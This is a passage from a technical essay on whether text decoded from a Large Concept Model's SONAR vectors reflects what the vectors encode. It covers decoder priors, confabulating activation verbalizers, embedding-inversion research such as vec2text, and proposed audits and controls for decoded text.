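Barrault and colleagues trained their second decoder on noisy vectors so that it would recover the intended sentence when the LCM's prediction is slightly wrong. But a decoder that tolerates such errors can also turn a bad vector into a normal-looking sentence.

An idealized decoder shows how the two effects are related. Assume that training adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 1,024 numbers, and ignore the slight shrinking of the vector that accompanies it. For two candidate sentences a and b, the best possible decoder follows Bayes' rule:

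log [p(a | v) ÷ p(b | v)] = log [p(a) ÷ p(b)] + (‖v − E(b)‖² − ‖v − E(a)‖²) ÷ 2σ²

The first term on the right is the prior, or how much more common a is than b. The second is the evidence from the vector. More training noise means a larger σ, which gives the vector less weight.

Suppose sentence a, "The river rose two metres", is four times as common in the training text as sentence b, "The river rose three metres", and the LCM predicts b's vector exactly. If d is the distance between the two vectors, the decoder writes b only when d² ÷ 2σ² is greater than log 4, or when d is greater than about 1.67σ. If the vectors are closer, the decoder writes "two metres" even though the LCM's prediction was exact.

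The same decoder removes random noise very well when the vectors are farther apart. If d is 5σ, the ideal decoder would recover the rarer sentence about 99% of the time, even though the noise has a total length of about 32σ, more than six times the distance between the sentences. Almost all of the noise points in directions that don't affect the choice between the two sentences.

But an LCM's errors need not be random. A model that averages likely continuations makes errors along the lines between their vectors, and shifts in those directions affect which continuation the decoder chooses. At the midpoint between two vectors, the second term is zero, so the prior alone determines the choice, however little noise was used in training.

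When the error in a predicted vector is random and the competing sentences are several standard deviations of that error apart, the decoder probably recovers the intended sentence more often than it hides the error. The reverse is probably true when the vector lies between sentences, or when the sentences differ only in a detail that barely changes the vector. The published comparison of the two decoders used embeddings of real sentences, with and without artificial noise, so it does not show which outcome is more common with the vectors an LCM predicts.

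Even slight random noise can produce fluent errors. Kersting and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of two consecutive sentences and produced ten decodings of each. The first sentence mentioned discount rates of three percent and seven percent, but two of its decodings gave a range of three to seven percent. The second was about regulatory costs, and one of its decodings omitted "2020 USD", which gave the year of the prices, and added an annual cost of "$20 million". The decodings stayed on topic, and most of the errors would be hard to spot without the originals. The experiment does not show whether the noise changed the content of the vectors or made the decoder rely more on its prior.

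### What activation verbalizers add from their own knowledge

Researchers have studied a similar problem in verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's internal states (activations). In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether these descriptions reveal anything beyond the text the other model read and what the verbalizer itself learned.

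The experiments tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token into a prompt for the verbalizer and needs no extra training when the verbalizer is the same model as the one under study. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations for a whole text. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each served as both the model under study and the verbalizer.

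The first control removed the activations, leaving only the text and the question. Llama then averaged 64% on six sets of factual questions, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizers LIT and Patchscopes averaged 64% and 38%. For Ministral, the averages were 68% with the text alone, 61% with LIT and 27% with Patchscopes. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer decoded anything from the activations other than the text.

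A second control used a separate model trained to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Llama then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone and again averaged 64%. The activations held enough of the text to account for LIT's results.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the model under study on their biographies. In one version, a person's country, favourite food and other attributes were typical of someone with that name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The verbalizer had not seen the biographies. Averaged over six attributes, Llama's accuracy was:

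| Method | Typical attributes | Shuffled attributes | Made-up attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and question only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The verbalizers were most accurate when the answer could be guessed from a name. When given activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, they produced the original, typical attributes more often than the shuffled ones that model had learned. The 12% for Patchscopes probably includes chance matches, because the method produces many outputs and the scoring gives credit if any of them is correct.

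Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training only the verbalizer on made-up biographies. The model being described had never seen these facts, so a faithful description of it should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%. Chance explains some of the correct answers, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this test. Even so, the result suggests that a verbalizer can attribute its own knowledge to the model it describes.

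Natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe a state in words that let another model rebuild it, also add unsupported details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four released by Anthropic. Using only the descriptions, another model could answer 79–86% of classification questions about the source text, but the source contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the descriptions' claims. In one case, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. When Lek and colleagues trained similar systems, the descriptions became more informative but less well supported. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), summarizing the original autoencoder study, notes that claims about themes were supported more often than specific claims.

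These results apply only partly to SONAR. The questions about invented people required facts that the text did not state, while SONAR's decoder only has to restate a sentence. The decoder also receives no question or surrounding document to take an answer from. With a genuine embedding, it should guess much less than a verbalizer does, and its English reconstruction scores are consistent with this.

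The comparison is closer when a predicted vector leaves a detail open, because SONAR's decoder can then supply a typical one. Unexpected details in the decoded text are therefore better evidence of what the vector encodes than expected ones. The decoder's prior could easily supply Paris as the location of a poetry festival, but is unlikely to supply a mining town on its own. A direct equivalent of the invented biographies would be to train an LCM on facts that contradict common associations, then check whether the decoded text reports them.

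Separating reading from answering can also help. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate, frozen model answer questions about that text. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. Someone inspecting an LCM already has readable text from SONAR, but any details the decoder invents would carry over into the answers.

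### Invented details in ParaScopes

ParaScopes comes closer to an LCM because it applies SONAR's decoder to predicted vectors. The text it decoded from Llama's internal activity usually matched the next paragraph's general subject but rarely its supporting facts.

The baselines show that the vectors carried more information about the subject than about supporting facts. With a blank prompt, Llama wrote something in a related domain in only 4% of cases, compared with 76% for the SONAR text. But when Llama received just the first five tokens of the real paragraph, its continuation shared supporting facts with that paragraph in 17% of cases, compared with 3% for the SONAR text. With the full preceding context, Llama's figure rose to 79%, so even the same model often chose different facts when it wrote the paragraph again.

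The published examples contain several kinds of error. One original paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The SONAR text was still about a poetry conference, but it called the event the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019", placed it in Cologne, and added that it was the event's 35th anniversary. In another example, advice about migraine "triggers" became advice about migraine "disorders", and every sentence made the same point. A third output was one sentence about the opening of new premises, written twice.

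Pochinkov and colleagues also mapped Llama's activity at the start of a document to a SONAR vector for an outline of the whole text. These outputs had more obvious errors. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs", and an outline about student debt ended by repeating the line "Increased Expenditure" many times.

It is unclear whether SONAR's decoder invented Cologne. The map may have produced a vector that clearly represented Cologne, which SONAR then decoded correctly. Or the vector may have represented a poetry conference in no particular city, and the decoder added Cologne. The blank-prompt baseline cannot distinguish these cases, because Llama wrote that text without SONAR's decoder. A more complex map with a hidden layer gave no appreciable improvement, so the linear map's simplicity may not be the main reason for the missing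 details.

For the same paragraph, the second ParaScopes method put the activity back into Llama, which wrote about "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]". Readers can tell from the placeholders that the details are missing, whereas SONAR's text gave a specific year and city. This is a single example of how a fluent decoder can hide missing details from readers.

### Controls for an LCM

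Several controls could show which words depend on an LCM's vectors. No one appears to have published any of them for vectors that an LCM predicted, although some related tests exist:

| Control | Result that would point to the decoder prior | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Random or swapped vectors | A detail is just as likely with an unrelated vector | The blank-prompt baseline of Pochinkov and colleagues, which used Llama instead of SONAR's decoder |
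| Several decoders or languages | The details differ between versions | Two English decoders compared by Barrault and colleagues on genuine and noisy embeddings |
| Token probabilities | Several alternatives are almost equally likely | *SONAR-LLM*, which uses these probabilities for training but not to check text |
| Minimal pairs | Unusual details turn into common ones more often than the reverse | Ten noisy copies of two sentences, decoded by Kersting and colleagues |

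An inspector could decode thousands of random vectors, scaled to match real embeddings, and count the names, years and figures in the text. The counts would show which of these details the decoder tends to add by itself, but random vectors may be so unlike an LCM's predictions that the decoder decodes them differently.

Swapping vectors is more precise. The inspector keeps the decoded sentence fixed, gives the decoder a vector from another sentence, and records the probability of each word. Comparing these probabilities with the original ones gives the vector's contribution in bits. If the decoded sentence is about how far a river rose, a vector from a sentence about tax law will make almost every word about the river seem to depend on the vector, while one from a sentence about another river that rose by a different amount isolates the contribution to the number.

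Lek and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to test descriptions of activations. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but differ in who lent the book. A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. Re-encoding the decoded text is a separate check that compares the whole sentence with its vector.

If the vector determines a figure, the original and noise-trained decoders should both output it. Their agreement is only modest evidence, because the second decoder is a further-trained version of the first and probably shares many of its tendencies. Janeiro and colleagues trained their new decoder for a new embedding space, so it can't readily be used instead. A decoder trained independently on the original SONAR vectors would be more useful.

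Decoding into several languages is easier, but a single network produces all the decodings, so it can make the same guess in each. Some languages also require details that others leave open. For example, French often requires a masculine or feminine form for an engineer where English does not, so a French decoding may add a gender that the vector does not contain.

Decodings in different languages can also disagree because of poor translation. When Duquenne and colleagues decoded the vectors of English speech, the BLEU score was 69.7 in English, 44.3 in French and 17.7 on average across 200 languages. An inspector should therefore compare decodings in languages that SONAR handles well.

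The decoder already computes token probabilities, which would show when a figure is uncertain. If "two", "three" and "four" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 as the number of metres a river rose, the inspector should conclude only that it rose by a few metres.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared ways to measure a verbalizer's confidence when it tries to recover a secret word trained into another model. When the possible answers were known, scoring each one directly gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples was the best-calibrated measure. Asking the verbalizer to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

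Both successful methods would suit SONAR. An inspector could score versions of the same sentence with different figures, or sample twenty decodings and see which details stay the same. But a word's probability may be low only because several synonyms split the total, as with "warned" and "cautioned". A high probability may come from the decoder's prior, so an inspector still needs the swapped-vector comparison.

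**Minimal pairs**, sentences that differ in one fact, were suggested earlier as a test of reconstruction. They can also test for the decoder's prior if one version is much more common than the other. Suppose a researcher encodes 100 sentences saying that a bridge is safe and 100 otherwise identical sentences saying that it is not safe. If decoding changes 15 of the "not safe" sentences to "safe" but only one "safe" sentence to "not safe", the errors favour the version that is more likely under the decoder's prior.

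This imbalance could still have two causes. The encoder may give both versions nearly the same vector, so the decoder has little basis for choosing between them, or the vectors may differ clearly and the decoder may override the difference. To distinguish these cases, the inspector could train a simple classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart and test it on new pairs. If the classifier succeeds where the decoder fails, the vectors encode the "not" and the decoder is losing it.

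With an LCM, the inspector would change the fact in the preceding text and keep the starting noise the same, so that random variation does not affect the comparison. For example, one prompt could state that the river rose two metres and the other that it rose three, in a context where the next sentence should repeat the figure. If the predicted vector changes but the decoded figure does not, the inspector would examine the later vectors to see whether the LCM uses a difference that is missing from the decoded text.

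## What research on recovering text from embeddings shows

Swapped vectors and minimal pairs test a decoded sentence by changing the decoder's input. Another test is to encode the sentence again and measure how close the new vector is to the one it was decoded from. Computer security researchers have built a method around this check to recover a text from its embedding, a task called embedding inversion.

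Researchers study how to recover text from embeddings because of privacy concerns. Companies often store documents as embeddings in databases run by other firms, assuming that the embeddings reveal little about the text. Early attacks recovered only some keywords or an unordered set of words, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). Then Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole passages word for word in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*.

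### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, treats inversion as a search. Given an embedding e from an encoder φ, it looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

recovered text = the x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many texts to try them all, so vec2text uses two trained networks to guide the search:

1. The first network receives e and writes a guess.
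2. The encoder turns that guess into a vector ê.
3. The second network, called the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. The encoder embeds the new guess, and the corrector tries again, up to 50 times.

An attacker must be able to run the encoder on any text they choose, but doesn't need access to its internals. A more thorough version uses beam search to keep up to eight guesses at each step, choosing those with embeddings closest to e.

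Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen:

| Round | Birth details in the guess | Occupation in the guess | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
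| 4 | 25 August, 1954, Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess is missing only a comma. The second has the wrong day and town, but their similarity scores are the same to two decimal places.

For their main test, the team trained vec2text on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, and their embeddings from GTR-base, an encoder made for text search. On new passages of the same length, correction made a very large difference:

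| Method | BLEU | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 0% |
| One correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% |

Two further experiments indicate that the recovered words came from the vector rather than from the networks' knowledge of English. In the first, the team trained a corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess. After 50 rounds it had recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for one that saw it. In the second, the team replaced the first guess with random tokens, and 20 corrections still recovered 50.0% of passages, compared with 51.6% from the normal starting point. If the words had come mainly from the networks' knowledge of English, starting from random tokens should have reduced recovery more.

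The 92% figure dates from 2023 and applies to short passages similar to the training data. With an OpenAI encoder and passages averaging 81 tokens, vec2text recovered 8% exactly. On 32-token extracts from clinical notes with fake patient names inserted, it recovered the full name in 89% of cases and the whole extract in 26%. Some of its errors were small and plausible, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

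### Replication, noise and commercial encoders

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main test with the released networks and recovered 94% of the 32-token passages. They had less success with the OpenAI encoder. Morris and colleagues had trained one inverter for 32-token texts and another for texts of up to 128 tokens, but released only the second. When Seputis and colleagues used it on 32-token texts, it recovered 4.8% exactly, whereas the unreleased inverter had recovered 60.9%. The encoder was the same in both cases, so most of the missing text was probably still in the embeddings. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a vector lacks the content.

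They also tested the inverters on passwords from a real leak, such as "lamborghin1", which a language model can't easily predict from context. The OpenAI inverter recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR inverter recovered none.

Morris and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each embedding before storing it, to defend against text recovery. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number cut vec2text's BLEU score from 80.4 to 10.3 but barely affected search quality, which fell from 0.302 to 0.296. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern. They also rounded the embeddings to 8 bits per number, which on one collection cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 and left search quality unchanged. Recovering exact wording seems to require finer detail in the vector than recovering the general subject, as it did when Barrault and colleagues rounded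 SONAR vectors.

Noise hides the text less well than those figures suggest. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a network to remove the noise first, using only noisy embeddings. On GTR-base vectors with the same amount of noise, the BLEU scores were:

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 |
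| Separate denoiser, then inversion | 36.2 |
| Denoiser and inverter trained further together | 48.8 |
| Vec2text on vectors without noise | 62.5 |

Wang and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why ordinary vec2text fails. Noise of 0.01 in each of 768 numbers moves a vector by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, away from the region where real texts lie. The corrector then adjusts its guesses to match the noise as well as the meaning. In their setting, the encoder also adds fresh noise to every guess, so the difference between the target and guess vectors contains about 0.39 of noise. As the guesses improve, noise makes up a larger share of the difference the corrector is meant to reduce.

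Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five corrections and no beam search. They counted a decoded text as an exact match even if it differed from the original in capitalization or surrounding spaces.

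| Type of text | Exact, OpenAI | Exact, Mistral | Exact, GTR-base | BERTScore, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% | 97.9 |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 95.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 91.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 90.7 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 67.7 |

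For all three encoders, BERTScore was above 87 on every kind of prose. On code it ranged from 47.1 to 67.7.

In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, vec2text recovered only 9% of the Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, the same encoder as in the 92% result. They had trained their inverter on web passages instead of Wikipedia and searched much less thoroughly. These rates are therefore not a sign that newer encoders protect text better.

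The health-related instructions may have done best because so many follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". An inverter can complete a familiar pattern without getting every word from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the control that would measure this, which is to give the inverter the embedding of a different text and see how much it still gets right. With all three encoders, vec2text recovered the general instructions less often after a language model had paraphrased them. This fits the same explanation, but the paraphrasing may also have made the sentences harder to recover for other reasons.

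### Exact matches and similar sentences

With OpenAI's encoder, the recovered text differed from the original for about three quarters of the general instructions, yet the average BERTScore was 95.1. An attacker doesn't need an exact match, because a close paraphrase of a private message is still a leak. But someone reading decoded text to learn what a model is reasoning about needs to know what changed, and BERTScore can stay high when a word is replaced by a wrong one of the same type. Elaasar and Lopes note that they did not separately measure how well names, numbers or other sensitive details were recovered.

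High similarity therefore supports claims about a sentence's topic, while exact recovery also supports claims about its details. The Nabo Gass example shows that this also applies to similarity between vectors. At a similarity of 0.99, the recovered text had the right occupation but the wrong date and town.

Exact match can also be too strict. The third guess about Gass failed only because it was missing a comma. A better measure for a readout would lie between the two and count how often each fact survives, as the minimal-pair test does.

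### Searching without training an inverter

Vec2text needs a new pair of networks for each encoder. More recent methods avoid this by having an existing language model propose texts and using the encoder to choose among them. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes one called ZSinvert. It starts with a rough candidate written from an open-ended prompt, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, keeping at each stage the wording whose embedding is most similar to the target.

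Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, build the text one token at a time. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 continuations, and the search ranks each by

score = language-model preference + c × similarity to the target

after putting both terms on a common scale. Encoding every candidate with a commercial service would be expensive, so the method encodes most of them with a free local model and learns, during the search, how to convert the results into the target encoder's space. The weight c rises as that conversion becomes more accurate.

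On web passages embedded with OpenAI's larger encoder, Zero2Text scored 26.1 on ROUGE-L. Vec2text scored about 9, but only because Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples instead of millions. The recovered text keeps the subject better than the wording. One original passage described BACnet as a communication protocol used mainly in building automation and in heating and ventilation. Zero2Text's version kept the name and the link to building automation, left out heating and ventilation, and added a claim not in the original, that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry. Zero2Text scores candidate text partly by its probability under the language model, so a likely addition can survive even if the embedding gives it little support.

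When Wang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on noisy vectors from GTE-base, another search encoder, its texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, higher than the 0.92 that vec2text achieved on clean vectors. But they shared almost no wording with the originals, with a BLEU score of 1 against vec2text's 44. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had seen very few reconstructions with high similarity and low BLEU. This is probably because vec2text's networks learned from real passages and so tend to produce similar text, while a search that only maximises similarity can find odd strings whose embeddings happen to be close to the target. A close match from such a search is therefore weaker evidence that the text resembles the original.

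*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes small inverters that do not use the encoder after training. They reached accuracies of 75% to 81% on four encoder set-ups, but each set-up needed separate training. Because the inverters don't re-encode the text they produce, they can't detect their own errors.

### From genuine embeddings to predicted ones

Like vec2text's first network, SONAR's decoder writes a sentence from a vector in a single pass. Its output is far better than vec2text's first guess from a GTR-base embedding, because Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR's encoder and decoder together. The inversion research adds a correction loop. No one appears to have published a corrector for SONAR, though Meta has released everything needed to train one. A corrector would help test the first premise of the argument for trusting decoded text.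 If it recovered a figure that the decoder had got wrong, the vector must have contained that figure, and the error must have come from decoding.

The inversion results are good evidence that ordinary embeddings hold much of the text they came from, but they don't show the same for an LCM's predictions. Every experiment above made a vector from a text, sometimes damaged the vector, and scored the recovered text against the original. A predicted embedding wasn't made from a text, so there is no original to recover or score against. The search will still return text, even if no text has an embedding close to the predicted one.

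An attacker can also tell when to stop searching. Morris and colleagues assume that two texts rarely have the same embedding, so a guess whose embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target must be the original text. A search on an LCM's prediction has to stop at some distance from its target, so it lacks that confirmation.

The nearest precedent may be decoding speech from brain recordings, which *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) does with a vec2text-style loop. Outside the laboratory, the target vector would have to be an estimate, because no one would have the text to encode. But the recording still corresponds to a real sentence, so researchers can check the decoded text against it in tests. An LCM's prediction is harder to check this way, because the next sentence in a real document is only one of many that the model could reasonably have predicted.

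The noise experiments are a partial guide to predicted vectors, which also lie away from the embeddings of real sentences. An inspector has one advantage over the attacker in Wang and colleagues' study, because SONAR's encoder adds no noise to the guesses and only the target is displaced. But an LCM's errors may shift a vector from one plausible sentence towards another, and a denoiser trained on random noise would not be designed to remove such errors.

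Removing the displacement could also make the decoded text less informative about what the LCM received, even if the text reads better. The LCM's later steps receive the predicted vector as it is, including any part that a denoiser would remove. An attacker can discard whatever the noise added because the goal is to recover the original text. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training the denoiser together with the inverter improved the text but left the denoised vectors slightly farther from the clean ones, so better text did not mean a more accurate vector even when there was an original to compare with.

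### A nearest-sentence audit

Inversion can still serve as a check on an LCM if its question changes from "Which text produced this vector?" to "Which sentence comes closest, how close is it, and what else comes nearly as close?" An audit along these lines would have five steps:

1. Collect candidate sentences for the predicted vector v. These should include the output of both English decoders, several sampled decodings and some continuations of the preceding text from an ordinary language model.
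2. Add altered copies of the best candidates, with a different number or name, or with "not" inserted or removed.
3. Encode every candidate with SONAR and measure its distance from v.
4. Alter the closest candidates again, and repeat until the distance stops falling.
5. Report the closest sentence, its distance from v, and the closest rivals that differ in meaning.

The round trip is the simplest case of this audit, with the decoder's sentence as the only candidate. With more candidates, the choice between "two metres" and "three metres" depends on the encoder rather than the decoder, and the encoder is not biased towards common sentences as such. SONAR's encoder is free to run, so an inspector can test thousands of candidates without the shortcuts that Zero2Text needs. Euclidean distance is a better measure than cosine similarity here because the LCM also receives the vector's length, which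 cosine similarity ignores.

Because ZSinvert produced odd strings, the inspector should reject any candidate that is not an ordinary sentence, then rank the rest by distance alone. Ranking them partly by how likely they are, as Zero2Text does, would let the language model's guesses influence the result again. Some searches should also start from unrelated sentences. If they end at the same sentence, as vec2text's usually did, the answer doesn't depend on where the search began.

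Two distances can also show whether v lies between two candidates. Let d₁ be the distance from v to the closest sentence, d₂ the distance to a rival, and D the distance between the encodings of those two sentences. Then

position = ½ + (d₁² − d₂²) ÷ 2D²

gives the place on the line between them that is nearest to v. It is 0 at the closest sentence, 1 at the rival and 0.5 halfway.

The following example is invented, including all the distances. An LCM predicts three vectors, A, B and C. The decoder turns both A and B into "The river rose two metres overnight", and C into "The council closed the bridge to traffic". The audit finds:

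| Vector | Closest sentence | d₁ | Closest rival | d₂ | D | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The river rose three metres overnight | 0.045 | The river rose two metres overnight | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.01 |
| B | The river rose three metres overnight | 0.050 | The river rose two metres overnight | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.46 |
| C | The council closed the bridge to traffic | 0.150 | The engineers ordered repairs | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.48 |

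Suppose the inspector has also measured harmless paraphrases of such sentences and found them typically 0.06 apart. The remaining distances for A and B are then both small, but they support different conclusions.

For A, the decoder's figure was probably wrong. Along the line between the two figures, the vector lies at "three metres", and the remaining distance of 0.045 is almost entirely in other directions. Random error would produce this pattern, because an error of that length spread over 1,024 dimensions would move the vector only about 0.045 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.0014 along the line. It would have to move 0.025 to reach the midpoint.

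For B, the closest sentence is the same and the distance is nearly the same, but the vector has moved about 0.023 towards "two metres", almost halfway there. That is nearly fifteen times as far as random error would typically move it. The inspector can report that the river rose, but should give both figures or neither.

C is far from both candidates and almost midway between them. The decoded sentence is the closest one the search found, but calling it the vector's content would be misleading. The vector looks like a blend of two events, so a reader should see both candidates and their distances from C.

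### What a small or large remainder licenses

A small remainder, with every rival sentence of different meaning clearly farther away, shows that the vector is close to what SONAR would produce for the decoded sentence. This supports the second premise, that predictions lie near genuine embeddings, and makes it less likely that the decoder invented the details. The strength of this evidence depends on how well SONAR's embeddings distinguish sentences. If the embeddings of "may be available" and "may not be available" are nearly identical, a vector can be close to both, and the audit can't determine which one fits. Closeness also doesn't show that the LCM's later steps use what the sentence states.

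A large remainder supports only limited conclusions. The search may have missed a better sentence, which trying more starting points and candidates would test. The prediction may also be the embedding of the correct sentence plus random error. In many dimensions, such an error can be large and still leave the correct sentence closest, so how much closer that sentence is than its rivals can be informative even when the remainder is large.

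Trials with known answers would help separate these cases. The inspector could take real sentences, move their embeddings in random directions by a distance equal to the remainder, and run the search without giving it the originals. If the search usually finds the originals, a remainder of that size is compatible with a correct readout. If it usually fails, the audit can't support any particular sentence at that distance. Running the search on blended embeddings of two known sentences would show how often it finds both. Comparing the chosen sentence with the vector of an unrelated one would add the control missing from Elaasar and Lopes's study.

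If the search passes these trials and still finds no sentence close to a prediction, the inspector can say that none of the sentences tried describes the vector well. That is a reason to distrust the decoded text, but it doesn't show that the vector encodes a further thought, because the unexplained part could be an error that doesn't affect later steps.

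## Paraphrase drift, and what changes when text replaces the embedding

A search for the nearest sentence can measure how much of a predicted vector the decoded text leaves out, but it can't show whether the LCM uses the missing part. The fourth premise of the argument for trusting decoded text is that later steps use nothing in the vector that the text omits. Testing this premise requires running the model with the text in place of the vector and seeing what changes.

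Some differences between text and vector are only in wording. But the word "paraphrase" covers three separate processes, which affect an inspector in different ways.

### Rewording, restating and drifting

The decoder paraphrases when it writes "warned" for a vector that encodes "cautioned". In continuous inference this affects only the reader, because the LCM never receives the words.

The LCM itself paraphrases when it predicts a sentence much like one already in its context. Barrault and colleagues measure this by comparing the predicted vector x̂ₙ and the real next sentence xₙ with every earlier sentence xₘ:

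PAR = highest cosine similarity of x̂ₙ to any xₘ ÷ highest cosine similarity of xₙ to any xₘ

A score of 1 means that the prediction is as close to its nearest earlier sentence as the real next sentence is. Every model scored well above 1 on every kind of text:

| Model | Stories | Web pages | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| One-Tower | 1.94 | 2.24 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
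| Two-Tower | 2.09 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Quantized, vector target | 1.68 | 2.01 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Quantized, codebook target | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.59 | 1.60 |

If the real next sentence has a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest neighbour in the context, a score of 2.09 means the prediction has a similarity of 0.84. The decoder doesn't affect this, because the measure uses the predicted vector directly.

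A model can get a high PAR by averaging possible next sentences, without restating an earlier one. Suppose the sentence embeddings in a document share a common component and otherwise point in unrelated directions, so that any two have a similarity of 0.25. The average of many possible next embeddings keeps only the common component, and its similarity to any one sentence is √0.25 = 0.5. Its PAR would be 2, although it restates no particular sentence. The Base-LCM's scores may come largely from such averaging. Restatement better explains the scores of the diffusion models, whose decoded sentences fit the context much more closely.

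Paraphrase drift, the third process, is a change of meaning that builds up when content passes through text again and again.

### How far repeated round trips move a sentence

No one appears to have published a measurement of repeated round trips through SONAR. *Investigating representations in the embedding in sonar text* describes an experiment in which the embeddings of about 300 English sentences always seemed to decode to the original text word for word. That is better than the BLEU scores of 70 to 80 that Barrault and colleagues measured with the existing decoder, so the sentences were probably easy ones. When a sentence comes back unchanged, further trips can't alter it, because the same text always gives the same vector. A sentence that changes on the first trip may then stop changing. For example, "cautioned" might become "warned" and stay "warned".

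Chained translation is the closest process that researchers have measured. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. In one news item, which Llama-3.1-8B translated through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds the story was still nearly accurate. By the tenth, a bus was fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there was an explosion. The number stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but the currency, the vehicle and the direction of the payment changed.

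The team also split each passage into single claims and had another model check them against the original. On news articles, accuracy fell slowly through French with both Llama and Mistral-7B. Through Thai, it fell about four and a half times as fast with Llama and more than five times as fast with Mistral-7B. Decoding a SONAR vector into English is probably closer to the French case, because the models have plenty of training data for both languages.

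Repeated paraphrasing can settle into a cycle instead of moving steadily away from the original. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster switched between "safeguard" and "protection" and between "dominating" and "overpowering". On a scale where 1 means each text is identical to the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81. Translation back and forth scored 0.87, so each version closely resembled the previous one in the same language.

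These results are compatible. Two texts can be almost identical letter by letter and still differ in one fact, and a small change per round can add up over 100 rounds. A text can also stabilize after its meaning has already changed.

In discretized inference, an LCM would pass each predicted sentence through text only once, unlike in the game of telephone, and the new encoding would then stay in the context unchanged. Drift could still build up if the model keeps restating its own earlier sentences. Suppose the third sentence of a report gives the river's rise as two metres, the eighth restates it as "about two metres" and the fifteenth as "a few metres". Each restatement is a new prediction and a new round trip through text. The high PAR scores suggest that LCMs restate often. However, the model can still use the vector of the third sentence, not just the latest version. A model can also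 drift in continuous inference by restating imperfect vectors without any text in between.

### The substitution test

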